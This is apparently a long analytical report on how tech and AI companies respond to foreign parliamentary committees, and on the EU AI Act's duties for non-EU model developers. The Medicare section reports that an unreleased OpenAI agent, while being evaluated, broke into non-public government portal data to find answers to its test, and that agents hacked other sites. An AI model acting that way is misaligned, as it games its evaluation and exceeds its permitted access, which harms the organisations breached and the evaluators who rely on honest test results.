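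The committee called the companies back, along with Google, on 24 March 2026. All four had said in 2025 that they intended to learn from past events and make their platforms safer, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs to question TikTok, X, Meta and Google* (2026). X sent Fernandez again. Questioning the same companies a second time lets members check earlier promises, which may be more useful than one appearance by Musk.

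### Refusals in Ireland

Social media companies have often declined invitations from the media committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, even though Ireland should be in a stronger position because many of them have their European headquarters in Dublin. In April 2023 Meta and TikTok turned down a session on their future business models and Twitter didn't respond, according to The Journal's *Facebook parent company Meta and TikTok decline invite to Oireachtas committee* (2023). Hot Press reported that Meta told the committee it could add little to what members already knew.

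Meta, TikTok and Google attended in December 2023 to discuss riots in Dublin, but X did not (LBC, *Meta and TikTok explain response to Dublin riots and misinformation*, 2023). In January 2026 X refused to appear after a controversy over sexualised images of real people made with its AI chatbot, Grok. The Irish minister Patrick O'Donovan called the refusal a mistake because X was "operating in the jurisdiction" (Baker, *Are social media firms fronting up to public scrutiny?*, 2026).

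The companies seem more willing to attend when they have something at stake. Facebook, Twitter and TikTok appeared before the committee when it was examining a bill to regulate them, according to The Irish Times' *‘Wild West’ social media firms criticised for response to harmful content*.

After five teenagers died in August 2026 while driving the wrong way down the M9 motorway, the committee asked the companies to discuss content that glorifies dangerous behaviour. TikTok declined twice. The chair, Alan Kelly, called this "a slap in the face to the Irish public" and dismissed the company's reason as a red herring (*‘A slap in the face to the Irish public’*, The Irish Times, 2026).

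TikTok agreed on 11 September to appear before the Oireachtas media committee, saying it could now do so after talking to the police and the regulator, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok agrees to appear before Oireachtas media committee after initial refusal* (2026). It appeared with Meta and Google on 23 September. Kelly's criticism may have changed the company's mind, or the police may have removed a real obstacle.

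### An apology in India

An Indian committee got a response from Meta without holding a hearing. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that India's government was among those that had lost elections in 2024, although Narendra Modi had won a third term as prime minister. Nishikant Dubey, who chaired the parliamentary committee on communications and information technology, said he would summon Meta. Within days a Meta India executive apologised for an inadvertent error, and Dubey dropped the matter. He might have had less success with a harder demand, such as an explanation of how a product works.

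### What refusal cost the companies

None of these parliaments fined a social media company or punished an executive for staying away. Regulators did fine Facebook for mishandling data. The UK Information Commissioner fined it £500,000 in 2018, and the FTC fined it $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the earlier settlement. The FTC had opened its investigation in March 2018, months before the Commons committee published the Six4Three documents. The committee hoped the documents would help regulators, but it is unclear how much the FTC relied on them.

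Refusing parliaments' requests brought Facebook bad publicity, but probably did it little harm compared with the Cambridge Analytica scandal itself. Facebook's revenue rose from about $40 billion in 2017 to about $70 billion in 2019. Courts can do more damage than parliamentary committees. For example, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for over a month in 2024 after X defied its orders.

The damage from attending is harder to judge. Zuckerberg lost little by going to Brussels, where the format protected him, but Allan's "all of us" gave the Commons committee one of its strongest points against Facebook. That gives a company a reason to send a witness who knows little.

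### What parliaments learned without the chief executives

Parliaments learned some useful things from substitutes, but more from documents and former insiders. Christopher Wylie, who had worked for Cambridge Analytica, and Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook manager, gave evidence to the Commons inquiry. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied thousands of internal documents, testified in London to a committee of MPs and peers examining the draft Online Safety Bill. Haugen, an American, came voluntarily, and the committee could not have compelled her to.

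The committee relied on luck for these sources. It got the Six4Three documents because Kramer happened to be in London, and Haugen's because she chose to leak them. Courts were another route to such material. In January 2019 a US court agreed to unseal 135 pages of internal Facebook documents after journalists took legal action.

### Did the hearings lead to the Online Safety Act?

The Commons inquiry had some influence on the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which gave the broadcasting regulator Ofcom oversight of online platforms. In July 2018 the committee recommended that technology companies have clear legal liability for harmful content, and it later called for an independent regulator. In October 2018 the minister responsible, Jeremy Wright, told MPs that their report would be "quite helpful, frankly" in preparing the government's White Paper, a formal statement of its plans. The White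 Paper, published in April 2019, proposed a regulator. Collins chaired the committee that examined the draft bill in 2021 and was briefly the minister in charge of the bill in 2022.

But the government had other reasons to act. In February 2019 Margot James, then the digital minister, said that platforms had agreed to at least fifteen voluntary codes since 2008 and that many had still fallen short. The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old whose Instagram account contained material about self-harm and suicide, had made children's safety an urgent political issue. Germany had already passed its own law on online hate speech. The inquiry probably shaped the debate, but Britain might well have passed a similar law without it.

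It is harder to show that Zuckerberg's refusals affected the law. Under the Act, Ofcom can demand information from foreign companies whose services have links to the UK. It can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, and senior managers can face prosecution if a company withholds information. These powers are much stronger than those the committee had over Facebook. But Sharon White, then Ofcom's chief executive, had told the committee that any online regulator would need broad legal powers to gather information, and her argument did not depend on whether Zuckerberg came to London.

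## How have AI developers answered parliaments abroad?

AI developers have mostly answered foreign parliaments as Facebook did in 2018, by sending someone other than the person the committee wanted. X went further than the others in January 2026, when it sent nobody to the Irish media committee to discuss its chatbot Grok. But AI developers have admitted more than Facebook did, and some have asked for regulation that legislators were already considering.

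Nearly all the evidence comes from 2026. In October 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2025) published written responses from AI providers, who therefore faced no follow-up questions in public. A year later, committees in three parliaments wanted company representatives to attend in person.

### The European Parliament and Mythos

Members of the European Parliament wanted to question Anthropic in May 2026 about Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic declined, citing short notice. In June the US government temporarily made the company block foreign nationals from Mythos and a related model, Fable, which gave the members another topic to raise with the company.

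The Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on 14 July and asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy. The company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, who took part by video. Lexie White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that he described Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for helping organisations find flaws in their own systems. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had joined and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month. Greenberg also warned that competitors would have models with similar abilities within months.

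Many of the members' questions were political. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member, thought the US restriction showed that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had assumed. Kim van Sparrentak, also Dutch, asked how Anthropic would protect people in Europe and prevent anyone from using the model for geopolitical gain. Greenberg said the company would work with the US government towards a more predictable framework for its customers and for other governments, and said it welcomed talks with the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The answer was reasonable but committed Anthropic to very little.

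The members were annoyed about the witness. Greenberg had joined Anthropic only in April and described himself as a technical expert rather than a policy specialist, according to SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*, which summarises a report by Politico. He also seemed to be reading his answers, and some wondered whether an AI had written them. Van Sparrentak told Politico that Anthropic clearly "doesn't care about Europe". The company replied that it was working with the AI Office and the cybersecurity agency to make Europe more resilient, which may well be true but doesn't explain why Heck stayed away.

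The members had asked for Heck, and they wanted to know who would get access to Mythos and who could revoke that access, which an engineer doesn't decide. The engineer was an understandable choice for a hearing about a model that can hack, since he probably knew more than Heck about what it can do. But short notice can't fully explain the choice, because Anthropic had known since May that the Parliament wanted to question it.

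Sending Greenberg also reduced the risk of a penalty. The Parliament had withdrawn lobbyists' passes from Amazon and Monsanto after they refused to attend hearings, but it would have struggled to justify doing the same to a company that had sent someone, even someone the members found unsuitable.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gained access to non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating the model, which was unreleased, and it was searching for answers to its test. The company said the agent did not see any personal health records.

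OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing its training incidents, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later.

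Stan (2026) writes in *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* that OpenAI took almost three months to report the breach, counting from the breach itself. After learning of it in August, the company took between ten days and nearly six weeks to report it, depending on the date it found out. Ten days would be slow, and nearly six weeks would be hard to excuse for a government system.

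OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It also said its models had reached US government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the markets regulator, so the company was not being more careless abroad than at home.

### The Senate's invitation

A Greens-led Senate inquiry, chaired by Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, was already studying how AI and data centres affect Australian communities, industries, water and energy. After the breach became public, the inquiry wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Hanson-Young said the public had a right to know what had happened and that "this can't all be done behind closed doors".

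Both men declined. Their companies both said this was because the invitation had come only late in the previous week, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had asked for another date. OpenAI said it would stay in touch in case the inquiry scheduled more hearings. It also announced that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, would fly to Sydney to appear before a different body, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, on 6 October.

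The dates partly support the companies. An invitation that arrives on a Thursday or Friday for the following Thursday gives a chief executive on another continent very little time to prepare, and no sensible lawyer would want a witness to discuss a breach under investigation with four working days' notice. The short notice explains why nobody came on 1 October, but not why OpenAI offered Kwon rather than Altman for a hearing five days later. Altman would not have had to travel to appear by video, as Greenberg had done in July.

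OpenAI's choice of committee can also be read in two ways. Parliament had set up the joint committee on 20 August to examine AI's opportunities and risks, including national security, so a hacked government website fit its subject better than that of the Senate inquiry, which was about water and energy. OpenAI had also already sent the joint committee a submission. However, as Stan (2026) points out in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*, the joint committee had a chair from the governing Labor Party and, unlike the Senate inquiry, had not asked either chief executive to appear. OpenAI could therefore also have chosen it to look cooperative without Altman having to testify.

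Kwon was within reach of Australian law while he was in Sydney, unlike Altman in San Francisco, so the Senate inquiry could probably have tried to summon Kwon. But summoning a witness who had come voluntarily might have discouraged other executives from coming.

### What Kwon conceded

Kwon began by apologising and said OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He said it had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". He now thought it better to inform people early, even with partial information, and to make sure the message reached several parts of a government.

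He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency that runs Medicare, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This was probably the most important thing he said, because he described the breach as accidental and not very sophisticated, yet the Australian government appears to have had no way to notice it and depended on a foreign company to report it.

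Kwon promised that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, and had found no more involving Australian websites. OpenAI had said the week before that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review, using about 7,000 specialised chips to go through some 50 petabytes of data. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users did not intend.

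In his testimony, he shifted part of the burden to Australia by suggesting that its organisations invest more in protecting their websites, since other people might use agents to attack them on purpose. The advice was sound, but a little awkward because his own company's agent had just got in.

Parliamentary privilege may have made it easier for Kwon to be candid. It covered his evidence while the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. Outside the hearing room, where he didn't have that protection, he read a short statement to the press and took no questions. But OpenAI had apologised to Australians in a blog post the week before, so privilege can't have been the only reason he was willing to apologise.

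Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Jeffrey Bleich, its international special envoy. Orr said the company had checked whether its models had gained unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found no cases. He said Anthropic would have told the government about a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". This was easy to promise because the company had nothing to report in Australia, although its agents had hacked other organisations' websites elsewhere.

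### Were the questions too soft?

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian the day after the hearing that it was disappointing the committee had not asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied any (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*).

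Duniam's reply misses the point, because it is the committee's job to prepare its questions. Walsh's complaint has some support. Andrew Hastie, an opposition member, invited Kwon to give a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI for Australian parents and workers, and Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. The committee had Kwon for one morning and could have used that minute to ask who at OpenAI decided to wait, and when.

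The committee did get an apology, an explanation for the delay, the admission about discovery and a public commitment on reporting. The British MPs who questioned Facebook's chief technology officer for hours in 2018 ended up with 39 written questions. A harsher hearing might have produced more, or it might have made the witness more cautious.

The companies also had reasons to be agreeable. According to Stan, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted wider rights to train on Australian material and offered to expand their operations there in exchange. In its submission, Anthropic asked for targeted copyright exemptions and urged Australia to adopt frontier models faster for defence, but it also called on governments to impose safety obligations on AI companies, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Public opinion was also against the companies.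 In an August survey, before the breach became public, 44 per cent of Australians regarded AI as a risk and only 17 per cent as an opportunity.

### What the Australian committee recommended

On 12 October, six days after Kwon's testimony, the joint committee sent Albanese a letter of advice ahead of its final report. It recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports.

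These two ideas would apply differently to a foreign developer. Australia cannot post an expert in an office in San Francisco unless the company or the United States agrees. It has more leverage with the access condition, because the companies want to train models in Australia and the government can refuse to let them. But the condition covers only companies that want to train there. A developer that trains all its models in Texas and sells them to Australians through an app would have no obligation to the security agencies.

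David Pocock, an independent senator, said that the prime minister's office had checked a draft of the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw the marked-up copy, on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026). Pocock worried that the committee was serving a political purpose instead of scrutinising the government. Duniam and the chair, Jo Briskey, said that it worked independently. If Pocock is right, this affects how to interpret OpenAI's choice of committee, because a company negotiating with a government would be comfortable dealing with a committee close to that government.

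The final report, published in November, made more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee proposed an AI Safety Regulator, which Albanese had already mentioned on 10 November when he announced mandatory safety and security protections. The committee also called for a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI.

The committee's copyright proposals could be just as important for foreign developers. The committee recommended that companies pay Australian creators for work used to train models, with penalties for companies that don't. But much of that training happens overseas, so Australia would be penalising conduct in another country and would need a way to collect from the company within Australia. None of the recommendations is law yet.

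### London, 13 October

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in September, inviting them to a session on AI security on 13 October. It published the letters on 22 September. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether the law should require safety testing before release and whether companies accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents.

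The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists witnesses from all four companies: Lord Booth-Smith, who heads Anthropic's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa; Tom Duff Gordon, who does the same job at OpenAI; Owen Larter, a senior director at Google DeepMind; and Rob Sherman, Meta's vice-president for global policy. Booth-Smith sits in the House of Lords, so he was exempt from the committee's powers, as Facebook's Richard Allan had been in 2018.

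The committee ordered its witnesses cleverly, hearing first from outside experts and from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who said they had left over safety concerns. One former OpenAI researcher warned that the companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). The committee then put this evidence directly to the companies. Allan had an easier hearing in 2018, because Ashkan Soltani contradicted him only after he had testified.

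In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, criticised "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". Byrne wants new rules, so disarray helps his case, but the companies had disagreed in Sydney a week earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related incidents, while Google argued in its submission that existing laws already covered AI and that Australia could isolate itself by making its own rules.

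Even the agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic may be narrower than it sounds. The Australian government was considering mandatory reports of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, such as an agent entering a website without permission. The British committee asked about a much broader list, including deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and evidence that human control may be failing. A developer could sincerely support the Australian requirement but oppose mandatory reporting of everything on the British list, because a break-in has a victim and a date, while a company has to decide for itself whether a model's odd behaviour in a test counts as deception.

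The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry the next day and published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The MPs identified ten gaps in British law, including that there is no power to demand access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily. The MPs pointed out that this does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

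They also wrote that most of the advanced models come from firms in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". This understates Britain's power to make rules for those firms, but is closer to the truth about its power to enforce them.

The MPs were particularly worried about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. Yet the committee invited four American companies to the October session and no Chinese ones. The Australians didn't hear from a Chinese developer in Sydney on 6 October either, as the four companies there were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The committees may have expected Chinese developers to refuse, or thought American products mattered more to their voters. Whatever the reason, developers that answer questions abroad are getting more of them than developers that might not answer.

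### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's best-known exchanges in Canada were with ministers. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content, and that employees had debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI had decided that the account did not meet its threshold for telling them, a credible and imminent risk of serious harm.

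Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called OpenAI's senior safety staff to Ottawa. The company could have refused, because a minister's request has no legal force, although journalists called it a summons. Its representatives came on 24 February, and Solomon said afterwards that he was disappointed they had not brought any substantial new safety measures. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI wrote to promise that it would refer cases to the police more readily and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. Altman spoke to Solomon in early March and apologised to the town in writing in April.

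As in the Medicare case, OpenAI held information that a foreign authority needed, decided on its own whether to share it, and changed its policy after the press or a government had made the decision public. The stakes were very different, and OpenAI had a better reason to hesitate in the Canadian case, since a company that reports its users to the police too readily will report many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

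### Named people and named companies

| Who asked | Whom they wanted | Who came | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI minister, February | OpenAI's senior safety staff | The staff he wanted; Altman spoke to him later | Days |
| European Parliament's internal market committee, 14 July | Anthropic's head of public policy | An engineer hired in April | More than six weeks after an earlier request in May |
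| Australian Senate inquiry, 1 October | Altman and Amodei | Neither | About a week |
| Australian joint committee, 6 October | The companies; it had not asked for the chief executives | OpenAI's strategy chief; Anthropic's head of safeguards and special envoy | Time enough for OpenAI to send a submission first |
| UK business committee, 13 October | The four companies | Three policy executives and a senior director | Three weeks |

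Committees that invited companies got witnesses from all of them, while those that asked for a particular person got a substitute or nobody. Facebook treated committees that wanted Zuckerberg in much the same way, except when the European Parliament offered him a format he would accept. Five cases can't establish a rule, and the amount of notice may explain some of the difference, because the only complete refusal followed the shortest notice. But the European Parliament gave the longest notice and still did not get Heck.

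Altman could not appear before a Senate inquiry, but he did talk to foreign politicians in 2026. Prime Minister Albanese said he had raised his "extreme concern" about the breach with Altman directly, and Solomon also spoke with him. Talking to governments rather than the inquiry makes commercial sense, because a government can decide on copyright, data centres and whether to prosecute, and a Senate inquiry run by a minor party can't. Officials may even get firmer promises this way. But nobody outside the conversations knows what the company was asked or what it said, which was Hanson-Young's objection.

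It is less clear that committees lose much when a well-informed deputy comes instead. Kwon had the authority to apologise and to commit OpenAI to a policy, and Orr probably knew more than Amodei about what Anthropic's search for breaches had covered. Greenberg was a poor substitute because he could not speak for the company on policy, but a junior lobbyist would have been equally unhelpful on vulnerabilities. Committees might do better to tell a company which decisions they want to discuss and insist on a witness who took part in them.

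Parliaments also need to know what to ask, which is harder than getting a witness to attend. British MPs could press Facebook in 2018 because they had information from journalists, former employees and a set of court documents. The Australian committee knew about the Medicare portal because OpenAI had sent an email.

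## What does the EU AI Act require of a developer based outside the EU?

A developer that sells one of the most capable AI models in the EU must notify the European Commission of the model, test it and document it. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, so European regulators don't have to rely on voluntary reports like the email OpenAI sent to Australia. All these duties apply wherever the company is based, but one outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

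The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the main duties of model developers did not change.

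### Placing a model on the market

The duties fall on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 2 covers providers in any country, so a company with no European office or staff becomes subject to the Act when it first supplies a model for use in the EU as part of its business.

A developer can place a model on the EU market without charging for it, for example by offering a free chatbot or open weights that anyone may download. It may also have duties for a model that it never releases. In its FAQ, the European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a service that the company sells in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but it is not obvious where testing ends and internal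 use begins.

A European firm that adapts an American model usually doesn't take over the American developer's duties. The Commission treats the firm as a new provider only if the firm changes the model significantly. As a rough test, a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

### The 10^25 threshold

The Act puts heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Few people agree on how to measure capability, so Article 51 uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

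Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the compute threshold or, if earlier, after the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate a model's total training compute before a large training run begins, because they have to reserve the computers in advance. A foreign developer may therefore have to notify the Commission months before the model is finished.

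The provider can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category despite the amount of computing used to train it. It must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, and it generally can't rely on its safety filters, because the model itself still presents the risk they reduce. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission treats every version that a company builds from the same large training run as one model. A product that a company launches today under a new name may therefore legally count as a model from before August 2025, in which case the company has until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders often can't tell whether it does, because that depends on unpublished details of the training.

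Computing power may also be a poor guide to which companies need close supervision. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice on safety assumed that the heavier duties would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better measure.

### What every provider must disclose

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, and requires disclosure to three audiences (European Commission, *Article 53*).

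The provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluations. It has to share this documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. It must also cooperate with these regulators "as necessary", a phrase that is open to interpretation.

The provider must give business customers information without waiting for a request, so in one respect their claim is stronger. Firms that build the model into their own products need to know what it can do and where it fails, partly so they can obey the Act themselves.

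The company must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model, using the AI Office's template. A songwriter or newspaper that suspects a developer of using its work may never see any of the other documents.

Providers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. Article 53 doesn't require them to send the policy to anyone. One of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but don't bind on their own, extends the copyright duty to models trained outside the EU. Australia's joint committee similarly recommended payment for creators whose work companies use in training overseas.

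The developer of an open-source model below the threshold does not have to prepare the documentation for regulators or customers, provided that the licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model and that the developer publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on its use. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. Models above the threshold do not qualify for this exception.

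### The representative in Europe

Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the EU with a written mandate, before it places a model on the EU market. Friedl (2025) lists similar requirements in earlier EU rules on data protection, online platforms (the Digital Services Act) and medical devices.

The representative must check that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its obligations. It must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, give the AI Office whatever it needs to verify compliance on reasoned request, and cooperate in any action the office takes over the model. The AI Office can contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of the provider.

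This partly solves the problem parliamentary committees face with local subsidiaries, which may have no right to the parent company's files. Under the Act, someone in the EU must hold a copy of the documentation and answer the AI Office's inquiries.

The representative that a foreign provider must appoint has to resign if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking the Act. It must then immediately tell the AI Office that it has resigned and why.

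Whether a representative would resign and report the company depends in practice on whom the company hires. The Act's definition of an authorised representative doesn't exclude a subsidiary, and a subsidiary's managers are unlikely to report their parent company. An outside law firm could resign more easily, but it would probably know less about what was happening at headquarters. Article 54 sets no deadline for finding a replacement, although a company without a representative probably couldn't lawfully release its next model. Open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from the requirement to appoint a representative.

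### What the most capable models add

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

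Incident reporting is the only duty that requires the company to send a regulator anything without being asked. The other duties mostly govern how the company behaves, and Article 55 is vague about how much is enough, so a company could run a few weak tests and call them state of the art.

### The Code of Practice

To clarify the Act's vague requirements, the Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, which independent experts had drafted. Signing is voluntary. The code's transparency and copyright chapters, which apply to all providers, include a standard documentation form and a commitment to set out the provider's copyright policy in a single document, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. Customers who ask for more information may be entitled to it within 14 days, according to Latham & Watkins.

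The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires much more of a developer. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company first writes a framework explaining how it will judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It defines levels of risk for each and promises not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

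The weakness of this arrangement is that the company sets its own limits on acceptable risk. But it must justify them to the AI Office in a model report, submitted by the time it releases the model. The company has to disclose far more in this report than Kwon and Greenberg told legislators. It must explain why it thinks the risks are acceptable and what would change its mind. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a description of its security measures, and an outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

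A signatory may black out parts of the report only where national security laws that bind it require this, not for commercial reasons. The US government therefore has some say over what EU regulators can read in a US developer's report.

The company must include any reports from independent evaluators in the model report or, if it used none, explain why it qualified for an exception. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

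The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

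OpenAI, which has signed the Code, took at least ten days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after discovering it. A similar breach of a European health portal might have triggered the five-day reporting deadline. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, and the Act exempts testing before release. But signatories promise to track incidents over a model's entire life, including development, so OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that the promise didn't apply. It might have had more success arguing that access to some unpublished statistics was not "serious".

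### Who signed, and what happens to those who didn't

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known Chinese developers, were not on the list.

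So is Meta. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His claim that it goes beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 55 mentions neither model reports nor free access for outside evaluators. The Code's defenders can reply that a company has to prove somehow that it has assessed its risks, and that Meta is free to propose a better way.

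xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter. This is a slightly surprising choice, because the safety chapter is the most demanding, but it allowed the company to avoid the Code's commitments on copyright.

Under Articles 53 and 55, a company that doesn't follow the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta has to do this for all of its obligations, and xAI for transparency and copyright.

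Signing a code of practice doesn't make a developer immune from enforcement either. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption of conformity, so regulators need not assume that a signatory obeys the law. Companies sign mainly to have an easier relationship with the regulator. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

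### One release from start to finish

To see how these duties fit together, suppose the hypothetical Delaware developer from earlier, which has a subsidiary in Dublin, has signed the Code. On 1 February 2027 it decides to carry out a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, its first above the threshold. It plans to release the model in Europe on 1 September.

| Deadline | What the developer does | Who receives it | Source of the duty |
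|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Notifies the Commission that the model will cross the threshold | Regulator | Article 52 |
| 15 March | Completes its safety framework, and sends an unredacted copy by 22 March | Regulator | Code |
| Before 1 September | Appoints the Dublin company as its representative | Dublin company, which shows the mandate to the regulator on request | Article 54 |
| 1 September | Has its technical documentation ready, with a copy in Dublin until 2037 | Regulator, on request | Articles 53 and 54 |
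| 1 September | Submits the model report | Regulator | Code |
| 1 September | Explains the model's abilities and limits | Business customers | Article 53 |
| 1 September | Publishes a summary of its training content | Public | Article 53 |
| After release | Publishes shortened versions of the framework and model report, where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks | Public | Code |
| 1 March 2028 | Updates the model report, if the model has changed and is still among its most capable | Regulator | Code |

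If the company is running late, it can ask for up to 15 more business days to finish the model report. The AI Office must believe that the company is acting in good faith, and the company must submit an interim version that includes its reasons for thinking the risks are acceptable.

Now suppose that on 10 November the company learns that its model gave a Belgian user advice about medicines, and that the advice contributed to the user's death. The company has until 20 November to send an initial report saying what happened, how the model was involved and what it plans to do. It must then send updates at least every four weeks while the case remains open, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this may reassure the company's lawyers less about legal risk in Delaware than in the EU.

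If the developer had refused to sign, it would still have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative, prepare its documentation, publish the training summary and report the death. It would not have to file a model report on 1 September, but it would need other evidence that it had assessed the model's risks properly. The AI Office might well want much the same information.

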